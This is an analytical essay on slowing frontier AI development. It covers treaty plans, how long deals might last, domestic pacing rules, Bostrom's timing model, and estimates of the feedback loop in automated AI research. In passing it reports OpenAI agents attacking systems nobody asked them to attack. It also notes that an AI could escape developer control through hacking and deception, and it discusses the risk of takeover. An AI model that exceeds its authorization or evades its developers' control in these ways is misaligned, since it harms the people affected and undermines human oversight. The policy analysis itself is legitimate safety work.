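4. In about 2040, once people are confident that they have solved alignment, they go on to superintelligence. If they haven't solved it, the pause continues.

The timetable doesn't depend on knowing in advance how hard alignment will be. Kokotajlo says that ten years would probably be too short for human researchers alone, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could plausibly finish in a few years. The AIs of the mid-2030s may not be trustworthy, so the guards and monitors have to work even if they aren't.

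Slowing development for ten years also creates a new danger, because factories would keep making chips. If the deal collapsed in 2036, a new race would start with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as the old one and would go much faster. To prevent this, the United States and China would each be able to destroy the chips the other had installed since the deal, either with a remote kill switch or by sending in troops. Troops could reach the chips because new American data centres would be in a country near China, such as Mongolia, and new Chinese ones in a country near the United States, such as Canada. Kokotajlo concedes that the bargaining over who may destroy what could fail.

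Life would still change quickly under the deal. The economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in 2032 and 2033, and the signatories later have to cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs, and the others live on a dividend from AI production. This affects how long the deal would last, because the treaty has to survive several elections during the largest economic upheaval in history, which it permits.

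### Why the delay is ten years and not fifty

Alexander gives several reasons why the slowdown shouldn't last much longer. Treaties between rivals tend to break down after a while. China or the United States might have hidden the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors cannot find, and the group calculates that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms improve every year, so a dangerous system that needs a city-sized data centre today may eventually need only a university's equipment, at which point nobody could verify compliance. A longer slowdown would also prolong the time people face the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics without the help of safe AI.

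All of these point to a delay of a decade or two. The estimate for hidden chips is the most specific and probably the easiest to get wrong, because it depends on how much a small secret team can learn from the open research that Plan A makes compulsory. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether a poor chance of winning would deter cheating, arguing that China might as well sign the deal and run a secret project, since it would gain from slowing America down even if the project never produced anything.

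The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks the compulsory publication of research is probably the least likely part. A reader of the announcement objected that if voters are frightened of AI and angry with AI companies by 2028, some candidate will propose that the government take the companies over, and the scenario has no branch in which that happens.

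### Stopping outright, or limiting chips

Plan S has shorter and longer versions. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, is most sympathetic to a version that halts the growth of AI capabilities for at least three to five years, then allows much slower progress than Plan A does. Other supporters want more than 25 years. The AI Futures Project takes the idea seriously, and one of its members wrote in the discussion under the announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

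In the same discussion, a commenter who would accept a long Plan S also suggested a compromise called *Plan A\**. Governments would severely restrict the supply of chips but leave researchers fairly free to look for better algorithms. The chip shortage would slow that research too, because experiments need compute. The commenter thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years "in many worlds". Plan A\* is the only proposal here meant to gain decades without stopping research.

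Davidson, whose model of the feedback loop the group used for its November forecasts, has proposed something similar because of the danger from stockpiled chips. If governments ban new data centres and the ban collapses, anyone who wants to race must first spend years building them. Under Plan A the data centres would already exist, and the world would depend on somebody being willing to destroy them.

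Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it. But he prefers limiting algorithms, because governments can destroy a data centre but cannot uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than more copies of a familiar kind. Plentiful chips would also make it easier to use safer designs. If the safest design needed ten times as much compute as the most efficient one, a world with growing supplies could have enough to run it within a year or two.

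The commenter does not give enough support for the estimate of 15 to 30 years. The estimate assumes that progress in algorithms depends heavily on chips, and METR's findings at Anthropic make that assumption less certain. If AI systems do most of the work of improving algorithms, holding the number of chips fixed may delay progress less than it would have a few years ago.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, wants to limit both. In November 2025 it published a draft international agreement that it believes would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it at once. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The coalition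 would track AI chips to enforce the limit, and would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limit harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until development can proceed without catastrophic risk.

Plan A would make frontier research public so that everybody can see who is being reckless, while MIRI's draft would make some of that research illegal. One critic of Plan A argued that open research will probably lead someone to an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, after which restrictions on giant data centres will be useless. The critic wants the law to restrict what AI researchers may tell one another, as American law already does for nuclear weapons. Others pointed out that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. And if both governments supervised the secret research, each would learn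 of the dangerous algorithm as soon as somebody found it and could run it without the other knowing.

### How long a deal would last

Lifland estimates a 35 to 40 per cent risk that an international slowdown would decline within five years, with wide uncertainty. By "decline" he means that the deal either dissolves or becomes much less effective, and he considers the two about equally likely. If that risk stays constant, the chance that the deal is still intact after t years is

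S(t) = (1 − d)^(t/5)

where d is the risk over five years. This is equivalent to a risk of 8 to 10 per cent a year, which gives the following results:

| Planned length of the slowdown | Chance that it lasts that long | Average number of intact years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60–65% | About 4 |
| 10 years | 36–42% | 6–7 |
| 25 years | 8–12% | 9–10 |

The last column is the most useful for planning. Extending a planned slowdown from 10 to 25 years adds only about three years on average, because most deals would have failed by year 10. A 25-year halt would have even odds of lasting only if the five-year risk of failure were about 13 per cent, around a third of Lifland's estimate.

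The constant risk of failure is only an assumption. A deal that survives its first few years may become routine, with its own officials and inspectors, and be less likely to fail in its second decade. Mass unemployment or a war over Taiwan could raise the risk instead. The odds also depend on what counts as failure. If only outright collapse counts, and not a weakening of the treaty, the chance of lasting 25 years is about 33 to 38 per cent, and the chance of lasting ten is about two in three. A supporter of Plan S can reasonably use those higher figures, since even an imperfect ban would slow development somewhat.

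The table shows why Lifland would rather advance carefully than stop. If the deal collapsed after three years, people under Plan A would have spent that time working with better AI systems, which would have helped them with alignment research and might have improved their political decisions. Under Plan S, they would have had the same three years but much less help from AI. Lifland also guesses that a halt would be more fragile, because better AI could help develop technology that keeps the deal stable, though he isn't confident of this. If the risk of decline were very low, he would consider the plans close in value, with Plan S perhaps ahead. Even then, he would want people to reach superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years.

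The group's war games offer a little support. In one of about ten games that began with the players agreeing to Plan A, they limited compute so severely that alignment research made little progress for several years. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks roughly two games ended like this. But the group both wrote the plan and ran the games, so the games mainly illustrate its reasoning rather than test it.

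Defenders of Plan S answer that Lifland underestimates the danger of advancing at all. They say a halt needs one simple rule, that nobody trains a new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. Plan A needs regulators who can repeatedly tell good safety arguments from bad ones while companies press them to approve the next model. It also needs dozens of companies to contain TED-AI for years without a serious mistake. One critic doubts that AI labour would be worth this risk, because the tasks AI does well are not the ones holding back alignment research. Another thinks breaking the laboratories' momentum would take a complete stop of several years, and points to human cloning as a technology the world has largely agreed to leave alone.

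Kokotajlo's own account of how Plan A might fail partly supports these critics. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators mistakenly approve a dangerous AI, probably in the first years of the deal, and he ranks the collapse of the deal second. Lifland agrees that Plan S is simpler at the start and harder to get wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that a renewed race would have a 50 per cent chance of ending in an AI takeover, and that the work done by AI during Plan A would cut this to 35 per cent. If the deal has a 60 per cent chance of declining within ten years, that work lowers the overall risk by about 9 percentage points (0.6 × 15). Plan A is then better only if the chance of regulators approving a catastrophic model is below 9 per cent. If only outright collapse restarts the race, that limit falls to about 5 per cent. Nobody has a good estimate of how often such regulators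 would err, so which plan people prefer depends mostly on how much they trust governments.

The group's numbers also look somewhat optimistic when combined. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent and thinks AI takeover is more likely than not in a race. Lifland's figures imply about a one in three chance that the deal dissolves within ten years. If the race then resumed with the same risk of takeover, this alone would account for the whole 15 per cent, leaving none for the failure Kokotajlo considers most likely. The figures are consistent only if ten years of research would make a later race much safer, or if governments would usually repair a broken deal.

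### A deal in 2029 may come too late

When the group wrote Plan A, a 2029 deal would have come a year before the intelligence explosion it was meant to prevent. In the group's November forecast, automated researchers probably arrive in 2027, so the president who takes office in January 2029 would be trying to prevent an explosion that had probably begun more than a year earlier.

A 2029 deal has roughly a 30 to 50 per cent chance of coming before TED-AI, if the probability that the November forecast places after 2027 is spread out as in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast. If TED-AI came first, the plan's first several years would no longer make sense, because nobody could raise a capability ceiling gradually towards TED-AI when a company already had it. The signatories would have to go straight to the second pause, without the years of practice and research that were meant to make it safe.

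An earlier deal would help, but the preparations take time. Alexander writes that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare, so equipment ordered today would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028. Kokotajlo replies that a deal is possible without the equipment but would cost much more. Because the window is so short, governments may have to accept that higher cost.

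Kokotajlo had already changed his mind about the order of events before the new forecasts. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to do the same. China would take an American offer more seriously if the United States had already made real sacrifices. And if a company made a breakthrough during the talks, some restraints would already be in force.

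### Pacing at home

Several proposals for domestic action appeared in the second half of 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Amodei signed the statement, "Pacing the Frontier", and Fortune (2026) reports that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta did too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

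Many people can support pacing because the word can mean many things. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what it means in practice, so opponents attack supporters for things those supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that wouldn't follow. Leicht expects governments to attempt pacing soon anyway, and to use a bad mechanism if nobody has worked out a better one.

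The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in about a week after the employees' statement, gives four mechanisms. The group thinks the US government could start today with almost no preparation.

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | They can stockpile training data for later |
| Fixed shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research, 5% for anything else | Most of the time gained comes early, when it is least useful |
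| Older models only | AI may help with AI research only if its training ended at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Ceiling on risk | Each company may cause at most about a 1% chance of disaster a month | It needs honest and competent assessors |

Publication makes the 25 per cent share enforceable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, but a company has little reason to use the share for capabilities work if its competitors can read the results. Sceptics could support the rule about older models too. If AI contributes little to research, using a nine-month-old model puts a company at little disadvantage, and the rule becomes a heavy burden only if AI research accelerates sharply.

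The group would ultimately prefer the ceiling on risk, because companies could then move quickly when it is safe and would have to stop otherwise. In its example, going from fully automated programming to TED-AI at full speed takes a year and a half and carries a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover. The group imagines assessors who conclude that careful regulation could cut this chance to about 40 per cent while America stays ahead of China. Spread over three companies, that is roughly 1 per cent a month each. The group points out that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion flight hours.

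A monthly ceiling on risk also has a serious flaw for anyone who wants the transition to take decades, because the risk accumulates. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk every month, the total risk is 42 per cent after a year and a half and 66 per cent after three years. Under a fixed ceiling, a longer transition would therefore be more dangerous. Slowing down makes the transition safer only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the number of months grows.

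Amodei's proposals are much milder. The September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay calls for outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with China. Amodei saw little value in pausing in 2023, when studying alignment on the models of the day was like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Today's models are good enough to learn from, and Amodei believes that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk.

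In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turns this into principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay by Parekh (2026), Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

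These waits would add up slowly to the year or two that Amodei considers valuable. At 90 days for each new model, it would take four generations of models to add a year of delay, and at 60 days it would take twelve to add two years. Even these figures overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. The 14-day rule is more useful as a precedent than as a way to gain time, because it shows that a leading company can adopt a speed limit.

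Some critics object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A limit that slows every company equally tends to protect the leader. That is a reason for legislators to write the rules and choose the evaluators, but it doesn't affect whether development should slow down.

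Domestic rules that slow American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn a great deal from American models and may steal American methods. But this effect weakens as China catches up, so domestic rules can provide months or perhaps a few years of extra time, not decades. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing American–Chinese dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures now, so that an international deal is possible later. This preparation has little downside even if the sceptics are right about timelines.

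### What delay costs people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people take AI risk seriously, makes the most careful case against a long delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The 80,000 Hours summary of Kokotajlo's view compares even Plan A to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but Bostrom says that developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for ageing, which will otherwise kill the patient.

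Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive, and asks what would be best for them. On average they have about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everybody keeps the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy as long as

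(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97 per cent. The result, which sounds absurd, comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, an option hardly anyone in this debate wants. The more useful question is how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and Bostrom goes on to model that choice.

A stripped-down version shows how they work. Each year of delay, roughly 1 per cent of the people now alive die and miss the chance of a very long life. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it reduces p by more than about 1 per cent of (1 − p). With a 50 per cent risk, safety research has to remove at least half a percentage point a year. The best delay depends on where the risk starts and how fast it falls:

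| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 5 years |

A long delay is best when the risk is high and research makes steady, moderate progress. If research achieves almost nothing, waiting only means more people die, and if it is very productive, a few years are enough. Kokotajlo expects roughly moderate, steady progress from human researchers, so even someone who cares only about people alive today can support a slowdown of about a decade. The full 17 years would be hard to get, because Lifland estimates that a deal has only about a 20 per cent chance of lasting that long.

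Bostrom's full models also account for quality of life, people who value later years less, and special concern for the worst off. In many versions, the best policy is to move quickly until AI is capable enough to be dangerous, then pause briefly before using it fully, because researchers learn most about safety when they can study the actual system. This is close to Amodei's argument about bacteria and to the second pause in Plan A. It counts heavily against a 25-year halt starting now, when researchers have less to learn from. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

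One reply is that people might not lose so much by waiting. In Plan A, society has TED-AI from the mid-2030s, and Alexander expects it to cure cancer by 2035, well before superintelligence. If those systems halved the death rate during the pause, half as many people would die in each further year of waiting, and the best delay would be longer. Supporters of Plan S or MIRI's draft can't make this reply, because they would do without such systems for as long as the halt lasts.

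Other critics reject the premise that only people alive today count. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom himself calculated that, if all possible future people matter equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. A parent who would give up some chance of living to 1,400 to make their grandchildren safer falls between these two views. Governments do too, since they build flood defences for people who haven't been born but also answer to voters who are ill now.

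## Whether automated AI research will shorten the window

How much time a slowdown gains depends on how much automated research would otherwise speed up progress. If automation would compress ten years of progress into one, preventing that gains about nine years, but there is little to gain if automation would make little difference. Forecasts of one year and of twenty differ mostly because forecasters disagree about this speedup. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, as well as about when it might come.

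A laboratory could automate all its AI research and still have its progress slow down, though people often assume that full automation would be enough to cause an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes full automation from *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or training compute.

### The feedback loop in its simplest form

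Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory that gets no more chips. *Software efficiency* is the amount of useful AI work a given set of chips can do, so when it doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many automated researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more research than the last.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far. (Naam's r was different. It measured the feedback from AI's present, partial help, while this one assumes full automation.) Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers are there to do it. It therefore takes

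2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. With r = 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long. With r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much and takes 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes three months, the next three take 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 months in the first case, and 4.0, 5.4 and 7.3 months in the second.

| r | Time for five doublings (32-fold) | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
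|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 10 months |
| 1.1 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 1 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 0.9 | 18 months | 43 months |
| 0.7 | 30 months | 13 years |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below, but the change around 1 is gradual. A laboratory with an r of 0.9 would still get a thousandfold improvement in under four years.

The first doubling might also be much quicker than three months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands these companies now employ. Progress could therefore surge at first even if the feedback loop later fades.

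Taken literally, the r = 2 case is impossible, because infinitely many doublings would follow the tenth within ten days. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such a runaway requires the *generation time*, the time one round of the loop takes, to shrink towards zero. Large training runs can take three months or more. If three months remained the minimum, growth could still be faster than exponential, but there would be at most four generations a year, and people could inspect each one before it built the next. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model, so training time limits the pace less than these figures suggest.

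### Current estimates of r

Nobody can measure r directly, because no laboratory has automated all its research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) instead compared past growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their results beside other estimates and adds a new one:

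| What the estimate covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, from counts of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, from counts of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Counting papers misses ideas from elsewhere, such as a technique used in language models that computer vision researchers helped to inspire. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried a method based on OpenAI's own growth since late 2022. Each year, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency for language models in general roughly tripled. Ho and Whitfill give compute two thirds of the weight, which yields an r just under 1. But this method leaves out academic research, which has grown more slowly. Including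 it would raise r.

But the historical figures may also overstate what r would be with a fixed supply of chips. Some software improvements pay off only in very large models, so part of what looks like better software may be the result of more chips.

Chan and colleagues take averages from Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which give an r of about 1.4. They calculate that, with no other bottleneck, progress after full automation would reach ten times its present pace within about a year and a half. But those averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace. If it exactly doubled the pace and r stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would still take only just under two years.

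Tadepalli's deeper objection is that such models treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *efficiency*, the research output AI gets from each unit of compute, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, research still has to wait for the tasks only people can do, while more capable AI that is no more efficient has to spread the same chips over more tasks. An explosion needs a return above 1 on both.

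To estimate efficiency gains, Tadepalli started with the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. That compute fell about 3.2-fold a year, not counting the effect of better chips. Pooling this figure with three estimates of training efficiency gives an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, and the ratio of the two growth rates (in logarithms) is 1.07. The return on capability, calculated from METR's time horizons, is 3.45.

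Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are weak and the model leaves out the compute that experiments use. The model also omits any benefit from AI choosing research directions better than any human, beyond a gain in efficiency.

Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to prevent an explosion should limit efficiency, where the return is closest to 1. Lowering that return by about 6 per cent would be enough at the central estimate, but a cut of about 60 per cent would be needed at the top of the range. Nobody knows the true return, so a regulator could impose a mild limit and still fail to prevent an explosion.

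### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

The simple model lets extra researchers make progress without extra chips. In practice they have to test their ideas, and experiments use compute. A standard formula from economics makes the objection precise. If K is compute, L is research labour and Y is research output, then

Y = (aK^s + (1 − a)L^s)^(1/s)

Here a is the weight on compute, and s measures how easily labour can replace compute. Set K and L to 1 today, keep K fixed and let L grow without limit. If s is negative, the term with L disappears and output can never exceed a^(1/s) times its starting level. With equal weights (a = 0.5):

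| s | Output with 12 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 10 | No limit |

Epoch AI has argued for a value around −0.4. It knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where labour and machines can only partly replace each other. It said that at this value, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

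An explosion could fail to happen even without a ceiling. With s = 0 and two thirds of the weight on compute, a 1% increase in labour raises research output by only about a third of a percent. Ho and Whitfill point out that this divides r by three, which puts all their central estimates below 1. Equal weights would divide r by two, and their estimate for language models would then be 0.95.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, argues that s for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. It gives several reasons:

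- Factory studies compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two. An explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become cleverer and faster.
- Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, and estimates of s move closer to 0. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days.
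- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- A ceiling of 5.7 would mean that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers couldn't make progress even six times as fast, which Davidson finds implausible.

Sceptics can respond that efficiency gains don't reduce the compute that experiments need if only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, because those experiments grow as the models do. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This reply is good but not decisive, since some of that progress may have come from the growth in compute itself.

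The only direct estimate for AI laboratories supports both sides. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. As wages rose relative to the price of compute, the companies used much more compute per employee, which suggests that each can easily replace the other. On this result, s in the formula would be about 0.6 and there would be no ceiling. But when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, the estimated ability to substitute one for the other fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations and on the assumption that research compute was always a third of training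 compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

In April, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain from AI, and the company estimated that the gain would have to reach about fortyfold to double its overall pace. By October, METR found that the pace had nearly doubled, while staff informally put their gain at only about twelvefold. Chips seem to have held the company back less than it expected.

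Cotra's estimate that algorithms there now improve two to three times as fast makes an s of −1 look too low. We can't use it to choose among the other values of s in the table, which give speedups of 2.6, 3.0 and 3.5 with twelve times the labour. Their results differ clearly only with a hundred times the labour or more.

A bottleneck could therefore still lie ahead, as Davidson accepts. In 2025 he estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone would increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. That is a demanding definition of an explosion, and far smaller gains could close the window for a treaty that takes five years.

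### Eight times the code, less than twice the progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what that could mean for research, using assumptions that some colleagues dispute.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If code output rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, a standard model puts the gain in research output at

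8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The pace of progress rises by less than labour does, because it also depends on compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace grows as labour to the power 0.55. By that rule, the 2.8-fold increase in labour from writing eight times as much code makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

The gain could be smaller still. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though with only ten developers the true figure could be between 1.2 and 2.6. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4-fold, research output is up 2.1-fold, and the pace is up 1.5-fold. People also use AI to write things they would not have written by hand, and many of these are barely useful.

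Kwa's result of 1.8 is close to the AI Futures Project's factor of 1.7 for the autumn, although the two cover different months. The 1.8 figure is harder to reconcile with the twelvefold gain in labour that Anthropic's staff report. Newer models may explain part of the difference, as may AI's help with work other than coding. If the true gain is much smaller than twelvefold, each unit of extra labour has achieved more, and chips are less of a constraint, than the staff's figure implies.

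### Research judgement

Research also depends on knowing which ideas are worth trying. Nathan Lambert raised this objection in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* in 2025, arguing that AI is good at raising a score through rapid trial and error, but that the decision to train GPT-3 did not come from improving a score. Much of the work is looking through messy data and following hunches. Lambert's own team found by luck that a small set of artificial instructions also improved a model's mathematics.

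Lambert also wrote that AI was not accelerating in the areas people measured, but METR's findings have made that claim out of date. The argument about judgement has held up better. Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work, but only in some situations. They also report that AI completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

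This constraint may weaken gradually. A laboratory with plenty of chips can make up for mediocre judgement by trying more ideas, while one with few chips has to choose its ideas well. Poor judgement and scarce compute therefore make each other worse, and models that treat them separately leave out this effect.

### Data, and the step from AI research to everything else

The supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. Developers work around this by having models attempt problems, checking the attempts automatically, and training the models on the ones that pass. This works in mathematics, programming and much of AI research, but less well in biology, where checking an attempt can mean waiting for cells to grow.

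Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the dispute over other fields. Davidson expects automated researchers to find a way to learn from far less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's cars needed, so such learning is possible. An AI that had quickly mastered many unrelated digital tasks would probably have a general method of learning, and might need only a little real-world data to apply it elsewhere.

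Reed, the leading sceptic, replies that efficient learning can't make up for data that nobody has. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt would fail. Reed expects such delays to lengthen the takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, told Transformer that the bottleneck is already people. An exercise in resisting attacks, for example, needs expert attackers to design it, and only a limited number are available to hire.

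Reed also argues that simulation can't fill the gap. First, an AI in a data centre can't reliably tell whether it is getting better at a task it can't try for real. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Second, some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people react to something, so nobody can simulate what customers will think of a product before it is offered to them. Reed therefore concludes that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence, and that an AI improving only against its own tests would merely appear to approach it.

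One objection is that the AI need not know everything before it leaves the data centre, as long as it can learn quickly once outside. Reed answers that researchers would still need varied, real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. This answer is the weakest step in the argument, because mathematics, programming, games and scientific records already offer a great variety of problems. If a method succeeded on many problems that the developers had held back for testing, that would be fair evidence that it generalises.

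Reed's argument is still a good reason to expect a gap, perhaps of several years, between AI that runs its own research and AI that outperforms experts in every field. It is a much weaker reason to expect a later point of no return. An AI system could probably escape its developer's control with skill in programming, hacking and deception, all of which it can practise on computers, without knowing how to run a chip factory. A planner who accepts Reed's argument should expect Top-Expert-Dominating AI later but keep the same deadline for securing laboratories.

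### What to look for in 2027

Two researchers who worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discuss the possible bottlenecks in a note for METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The link they are least sure about is how far more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. Several observations in 2027 would help:

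| What to watch | Favours a short window | Favours a longer one |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Falls faster and faster, even where staff and chips grow no faster than before | Keeps falling about 2.5-fold a year, or more slowly |
| Algorithmic progress if AI raises research labour a hundredfold | About six times the old pace, or more | Four times the old pace, or less |
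| Small experiments | Their results hold in the largest models | Only very large experiments show what works |
| Companies' use of their chips | A growing share goes to their own research | A growing share goes to serving customers |
| Choice of research directions | AI's choices beat those of senior staff over several months | People still have to make the important choices |
| Fields without specially made training data | Models improve there anyway | Models improve only after companies buy data or put them to work |

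How companies divide their chips between research and customers is the easiest sign to misread. Lambert reasoned that if AI research were speeding itself up, companies would put research ahead of customers. But a company that needs revenue to buy its next data centre may serve customers first even if it expects an intelligence explosion.

Tadepalli's simulations suggest that the rate of efficiency progress, in the first row, matters most. Knowing it would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

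Outsiders can estimate that rate from published prices and scores, but the companies hold most of the other evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running automated researchers. To test the dispute over chips directly, Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. If the teams with few chips discovered nearly as much as the rest, Epoch AI's objection would be much weaker.

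## How long agreements and the means to enforce them take

The forecasts so far concern how fast AI advances. The other terms in the slack formula, the times people need to act, are easier to estimate because diplomats and legislators have made many agreements whose dates are on record.

### Four agreements and a failure

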